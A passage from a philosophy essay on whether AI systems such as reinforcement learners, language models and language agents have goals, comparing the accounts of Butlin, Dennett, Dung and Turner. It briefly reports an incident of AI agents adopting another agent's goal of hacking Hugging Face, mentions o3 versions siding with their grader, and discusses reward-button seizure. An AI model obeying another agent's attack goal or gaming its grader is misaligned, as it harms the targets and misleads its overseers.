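Some training methods also fall between supervised and reinforcement learning. Developers can let a language model attempt a task many times, keep only the successful attempts, and train the model to reproduce them. Each update is supervised, but it matches a policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model's first steps become more likely because they led to success. Butlin's account should therefore count this as learning that is sensitive to instrumental value. It is less clear whether the account should do so when developers use one model's successes to train another, because the learner did not perform the acts that proved useful.

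### Is a rewarded answer one act or many?

In 2022 Butlin denied that language models were agents, but the argument was about models trained to predict the next word. During that training, the model's prediction has no effect on the text it sees next, so it can't learn to influence its later inputs. When people later use the model to write a long passage, each word it writes becomes part of its next input, so influencing later inputs could be useful, but the model hasn't learned to do it. Butlin adds that even a model that looked ahead to later words wouldn't be an agent if it did so only to predict the next word better.

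Developers now also train language models by reward, so the argument doesn't cover them. Sripada's 2026 slides, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, present reinforcement learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems and give this puzzle as an example: Julia has two sisters and one brother, Martin. How many sisters does Martin have? The first step is to work out that there are three girls in total. Suppose a model writes this step and then the answer, and earns a reward only if the answer is right.

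If the whole answer counts as one act, the task is like a bandit problem. The model gets a question, produces an answer and receives a reward, and the next question is unrelated to the last, so by Butlin's standard the model has no goal. But if each word counts as an act, writing that there are three girls is like opening the door, because it earns no reward itself but makes the right answer easier to reach.

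The mathematics of training fits both descriptions. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the question and the words before it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

log P(answer) = Σ log P(word | question and earlier words).

The update is the same whether the whole answer counts as one act or each word counts as an act and gets the same reward. Yet the same calculation seems to produce goals under one description and none under the other.

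The verdict on Butlin's account can still be definite, because it depends on what influences the learning. Suppose the model starts half its answers by listing the facts and half by guessing. Listing leads to a right answer 80% of the time and guessing 30% of the time. Training will make listing more common because it leads to right answers more often, although neither way of starting is rewarded in itself. Monte Carlo control gives credit to earlier acts in a similar way, and Butlin accepts that as sufficient. So an answer that the model writes word by word is best seen as many acts, at least when the earlier words help with the later ones, while a one-word answer would be a single act.

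According to the course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin reaches a similar conclusion in a later paper, "The agency in language agents". On this view, reinforcement learning makes chatbots sensitive to instrumental value at the level of tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. But their developers train them on single prompts, not whole conversations. This training could teach a chatbot to write down a useful intermediate step, but not to ask a question because the reply would help it later.

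Even at the level of tokens, there is reason to doubt that the model is interacting with anything. Each word it writes appears unchanged in its next input, so it has nothing to discover about the effects of writing that word. This changes when the model can use tools. Suppose a model has to repair a program and earns a reward only if the program works at the end. It searches the files, runs the program and reads the error messages. What it reads next depends on both its actions and the contents of the files, and opening the right file makes the repair possible but earns no reward itself. Training on tasks like this meets Butlin's conditions as clearly as training on an Atari game does, so the reason he gave in 2022 for denying goals to language models doesn't apply to models trained this way.

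It is less clear what the goal would belong to. Training changes one set of weights, but a company may use those weights to run thousands of conversations at once, each with its own task. In a paper listed on PhilPeople, Butlin and others consider which entities associated with a language model, if any, are minds. They think the leading candidates are a single running instance of the model, a persona within one instance, and a persona that belongs to the model as a whole. The same choice arises for goals, because reward shaped the weights, but the series of acts directed at a result takes place in one conversation.

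### Goals without desires

Developers can also add files to a trained language model that record beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), call the combination a "language agent". Their main example is Smallville, a virtual town with 25 simulated characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One character had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the program repeatedly prompted the model for the character's next action, given its memories and goals. The character invited others and coordinated the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most leading theories of mind, language agents plausibly have beliefs and desires.

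Butlin replies in "The agency in language agents". According to the summary in *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he now counts a system as an agent if sensitivity to instrumental value can explain some of its outputs. Such a system changes itself in response to information about its goals, and so becomes more likely to reach them through a series of steps. The change can be in a file of memories as well as in the weights, so the Smallville characters count as agents. Butlin's clearest case is Reflexion, a kind of language agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses what it learns in later ones. His verdict on plain language models is more generous than it was in 2022. He now treats them as a borderline case, because they may or may not learn systematically enough from the text they are given.

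But Butlin denies that the characters' goals are desires, using an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds, although he sees nothing good about having it on. This state combines with his beliefs to cause action, as a desire does, but it doesn't seem to give him any reason to turn on radios. Butlin concludes that a desire must play a part in practical reasoning and must come from processes that tend to make a set of desires coherent, as when people's desires change because they frustrate one another. The Smallville characters reflect on their memories, but their goals are the ones their designers gave them.

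Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that these conditions are only typical of human desires, and that a single-minded creature could want something without meeting them. Radioman supports Butlin's first condition but gives less support to the second, because he seems to lack any sense that the radio matters, not a history of resolving conflicts. *Desire homuncularism* makes a related point about caring. On that view, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and perhaps language models have complex models of the world but goals no richer than a thermostat's. These arguments mainly bear on whether an AI system has interests that matter morally. A system could lack desires in this richer sense and still work hard towards a result.

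Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, thinks that different kinds of internal processing produce different degrees of goal-directedness, and that an agent needs some unity of purpose. A language model that takes on whatever task each user sets has little unity of purpose across conversations, though it may have plenty within one task.

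### Outcomes that guide choice

By a stricter standard, a system has a goal only if it represents an outcome and chooses its actions because of that outcome. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, calls this goal-directed control and contrasts it with habit, as psychologists do when studying rats that press levers. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats a similar ability, modelling what would result from different acts, as the essential property of agency.

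DQN doesn't meet this standard. In the game with the door, it would store that opening the door is worth about 9, but not that there is treasure behind it. R-Max does meet the standard, because it looks up what each act leads to. Butlin's 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* draws a similar contrast between DQN and AlphaGo. DQN outputs values for actions, which Butlin compares to feelings of motivation. AlphaGo has a separate network that evaluates positions that might arise, making moves towards good ones more likely. It does this without receiving any reward while it plays.

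Butlin accepts that the difference is important but doesn't use it to decide which systems have goals. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he counts reinforcement learners in general as minimal agents, and holds that those that search ahead with a model of their surroundings can act for reasons. Dung objects that searching ahead shows only goal-directed control, and that acting for reasons takes more, such as beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and reject them. The two disagree less about goals themselves than they seem to, because Butlin said in 2022 that his account wasn't meant to describe what it is to have a goal in mind.

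Whether a system meets this standard does not depend directly on whether its behaviour has functions. DQN's moves have functions, although it does not represent outcomes. A duplicate of R-Max that arose by chance would choose its moves by the outcomes it represents, even though none of those moves would have a function.

A language model can describe an outcome and a plan for reaching it, but the description might have no influence on what it does. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether models' preferences have an instrumental structure. It used 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One start might give a 70% chance of the good ending and the other only 20%. If the good ending is worth 10 to the model and the bad one 0, and the model values the starts only for what they lead to, the starts should be worth 7 and 2. The preferences of more capable models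 fitted this pattern more closely. But the models only stated these preferences, and the experiment didn't test whether they would act on them.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports an experiment on whether language models write better when doing so would bring about results they say they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt said that if the model's text won a competition, a sponsor would pay for some result, such as saving 60 giant pandas. No model wrote reliably better for results it had said it preferred, and even saving 1,000 human lives made no difference. But the models wrote better when the prompt told them to try harder, and worse when the sponsor would pay for something harmful, such as research into biological weapons. One reader suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake.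 The researchers doubted this, because harmful results in the same prompts did affect the writing.

The experiment is good evidence that models' stated preferences about pandas and human lives are not goals that guide their writing. It isn't evidence that models lack the goals they are given in a task, since a model that writes a better essay when asked for its best work is adjusting its behaviour to the requested result.

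### Goals as good predictions

Dennett first set out his standard for having goals in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which is about systems whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He later called this approach the "intentional stance", and held that anything whose behaviour it predicts well really does have beliefs and desires. In this minimal sense, a chess program has the goal of capturing the queen if attributing that goal helps to predict its moves. The standard requires neither a history of learning nor a represented outcome.

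Dung uses this as the lowest level of goal-directedness. A pocket calculator doesn't reach it, because it doesn't persistently seek or maintain any state of affairs. Dung also says that the best way to predict a large language model trained only on text is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because such a model gives probabilities for the next word and stops, much as a calculator gives a sum and stops, and it does nothing to make text easier to predict.

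The thermostat is the usual problem for Dennett, who allows that people can take the intentional stance towards it. They might say that it closed the switch at noon because it wanted the room to be at 65 degrees and thought the room was colder. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a "unity condition" that would exclude the thermostat. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different signs, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers all of these cases and no others. They are united only by the fact that the animal wants food. One simple mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so attributing a desire to it adds nothing.

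*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* gives the example of a blender. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might well say so if it spat out the oranges someone had put in, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. On this view, a system that can complete long tasks will usually behave as if it wants something, because long tasks go wrong in ways nobody can list beforehand. *Agency from a causal perspective* similarly treats adaptation, or doing things for reasons, as the most important mark of a goal-directed agent. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more robustly it adapts to a range of environments as if it had beliefs and goals.

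By this standard, some AI systems clearly have goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and they adopted it. Goldstein and Levinstein were more cautious about language models such as ChatGPT. They asked whether the models' answers were stable enough for goals to be the best explanation, and found the evidence from games suggestive but inconclusive. An agent's work on a long task gives an interpreter much more evidence than a chatbot's answers do.

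The Hugging Face case also shows how a system can acquire a goal after training. The agents may never have been rewarded for attacking that website, so the attack may have no direct function. But it could still have a derived function, as a chameleon's new shade of yellow does, if training gave the model a general disposition to carry out whatever task its input describes. Whether following another AI agent's instruction has a derived function depends on which instructions training rewarded the model for following.

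Dennett's standard is useful for predicting what a system will do next. Under it, DQN and its mimic have the same goals, and so do an accidental duplicate and the original. But the standard therefore gives no grounds for saying that a system is failing at something it was trained to do, unless its present behaviour already suggests that it is trying to do it.

### Reward and what a system wants

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that a trained system's goal, if it has one, need not be reward just because reward shaped the system. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, and expects that most systems trained by reward will not be reward optimisers.

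In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever processing led up to it, which was probably about trash. The robot may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but training has never strengthened any tendency to seek button presses, so the robot has no particular reason to seize the button. It might even avoid seizing it, because a robot that came to care about the button would put away less trash.

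Turner also argues that we can't conclude that a system will want reward just because training selected for reward. Natural selection favoured genes for spreading themselves, yet people don't mainly want to spread their genes. Similarly, if a system earns reward only by reaching a place that contains the only red object, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching that place and reaching red objects.

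This seems right, and Butlin supports it in a 2026 talk by pointing out that in ordinary model-free training, the reward arrives only after the network has produced its output, so it doesn't affect how the network processed the input. One exception is algorithm distillation, where the network's input includes past rewards, so it can connect them with what it did earlier and act differently as a result.

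Turner's argument is weaker as a prediction about current systems. A note added in 2023 limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which excludes algorithms such as R-Max that choose the sequence of acts with the highest expected reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner also admits to not having analysed systems that start as language models. Such a system has been trained on text about rewards and tests, so it may already have thoughts about what will score well, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them just as it strengthens the robot's thoughts about trash. The later versions of o3 that sided more with the grader may be an example.

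Turner's argument also shows that knowing a system's goal in Butlin's sense is not enough to predict what the system will do. Butlin's account seems to give the same goal to a CoinRun network that runs to the right and to one that looks for the coin, because the same kind of reward shaped both. When the coin is moved, the network that runs past it fails to achieve that goal. This makes sense if a goal is a standard of success that comes from a system's history, rather like a function that belongs to the whole system. Turner is interested in what the system will pursue when reward is separated from the things that usually accompany it.

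The table below leaves out Turner's argument because it is about which goals a system acquires, not whether it has any. The last row is for a language model that uses tools and was trained by reward on multi-step tasks.

| System | Dretske: a learned response to a state that tracks something | Butlin: learning that is sensitive to instrumental value | A represented outcome that guides choice | Dennett: a goal that helps to predict behaviour |
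|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, because it doesn't learn | No, because it doesn't learn | No, because it doesn't compare outcomes | Yes, in a very thin sense, unless one simple mechanism explaining all its behaviour rules it out |
| AlexNet | Yes | No, because its labels don't affect what it sees next | No | Probably not, as with a pocket calculator |
| Game-playing agent | Yes | Yes | No for DQN, but yes for a system that looks ahead, such as R-Max | Yes |
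| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the outcomes it describes guide what it does | Yes, when it keeps working towards a result despite obstacles |
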